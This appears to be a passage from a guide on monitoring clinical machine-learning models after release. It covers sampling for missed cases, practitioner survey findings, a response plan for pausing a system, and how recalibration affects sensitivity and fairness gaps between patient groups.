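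Withholding treatment from patients who seem to be in danger would usually be unethical. A hospital can instead give extra tests to a random sample of patients the model did not flag, which reveals missed cases without denying anyone care. This takes many tests if illness is rare. In the earlier clinic example, only 2 of the 344 unflagged people in group B are ill when the system works properly.

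A more efficient method is to test everyone just below the threshold and one in ten of the rest, then count each case found among the rest as ten. The hospital also needs a record of when each warning appeared and when staff first acted, as in the tests of the Epic sepsis model.

### What practitioners do and lack

The seven focus groups had 37 participants from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Six of the groups tracked the distribution of predictions, but only four tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses, and three measured accuracy when they had feedback. Four split their results by commercial segments such as country or type of customer. An operator concerned about fairness would need to add others, such as age or ethnicity.

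Data faults were the most common kind of failure. One team discovered after several months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Teams also complained of false alarms, and one reduced them by acting only when several signals, such as missing inputs and unusual predictions, changed together. Many relied on other people, such as colleagues, to notice mistakes.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, including research papers and the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 had tested it offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine had evaluated it in live use. The sources gave relatively little attention to fairness, and only two covered changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Because 39 of the 94 sources were tool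 websites, these counts reflect what vendors and researchers publish more than what operators do.

Naveed and colleagues also found that detecting problems and sending alerts are mostly automated, but people still do most of the investigating and responding. An alert is therefore of little use unless somebody has the time and authority to act on it.

### The response plan

The operator should agree on a response before release, with a named person for each decision. A plan for the clinic might look like this:

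| Signal | Person to tell | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unusual inputs | Engineer on duty, the same day | Look for a fault and estimate its effect |
| Alarm on a group's chart | Clinical lead and developer, within a day | Send the group's cases to specialists and review recent errors |
| Confirmed sensitivity below the agreed minimum | Manager with authority to stop the system | Compare with doctors working alone, then decide whether to pause |
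| Serious harm, or a fault of unknown extent | The same manager, immediately | Pause first and investigate afterwards |

Bissoto and colleagues recommend specialist review and separate monitoring for any group with a performance gap, even if nobody can explain the gap. A false alarm would mean some extra work for specialists.

A pause needs stronger grounds, because patients then depend on whatever replaces the system. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, from 2022, lists as unresolved the question of when a change in fairness justifies a pause. One reasonable test is to compare the system with the alternative. At a sensitivity of 80%, the system misses 4 of group B's 20 cases a month. If doctors working alone would miss two, pausing the system for group B prevents two missed cases a month, provided the doctors can take on 400 more patients. If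 they would miss five, a pause leads to one more missed case a month. During the silent trial, the clinic can measure how well doctors do alone, before they come to rely on the system.

Whether to retrain depends on what caused the change. A broken data feed needs to be repaired, since retraining on the faulty records would build the errors into the model. If only the prevalence of the outcome has changed, recalibration may be enough. Retraining makes sense if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, or if new kinds of patients have arrived and the operator has enough reliable labels for them.

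Even a simple update can have side effects. Davis and colleagues used an automatic procedure that recalibrated each model when its predictions for the whole population became less accurate. It recalibrated the readmission model six times in ten years. This restored accuracy and calibration and returned the accuracy gap between men and women to near its original size, but sensitivity fell below its starting level. Readmissions had become rarer, so recalibration probably lowered the predicted risks while the threshold for flagging a patient stayed at 8.8%.

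For pneumonia, recalibration improved accuracy for Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them. It also improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of the cases, than for women, so in later years the calibration gap between the sexes was larger than it would have been without the updates. The larger gap is not a reason to reject the updates, since without them the gap narrowed only because predictions for men got worse.

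Before releasing an updated model, the developer should test the old and new models on the same recent cases, compare their results for every group, and check whether the decision threshold is still appropriate. The operator should keep the old model in case the new one fails, and restart each group's chart with a baseline from the new model.
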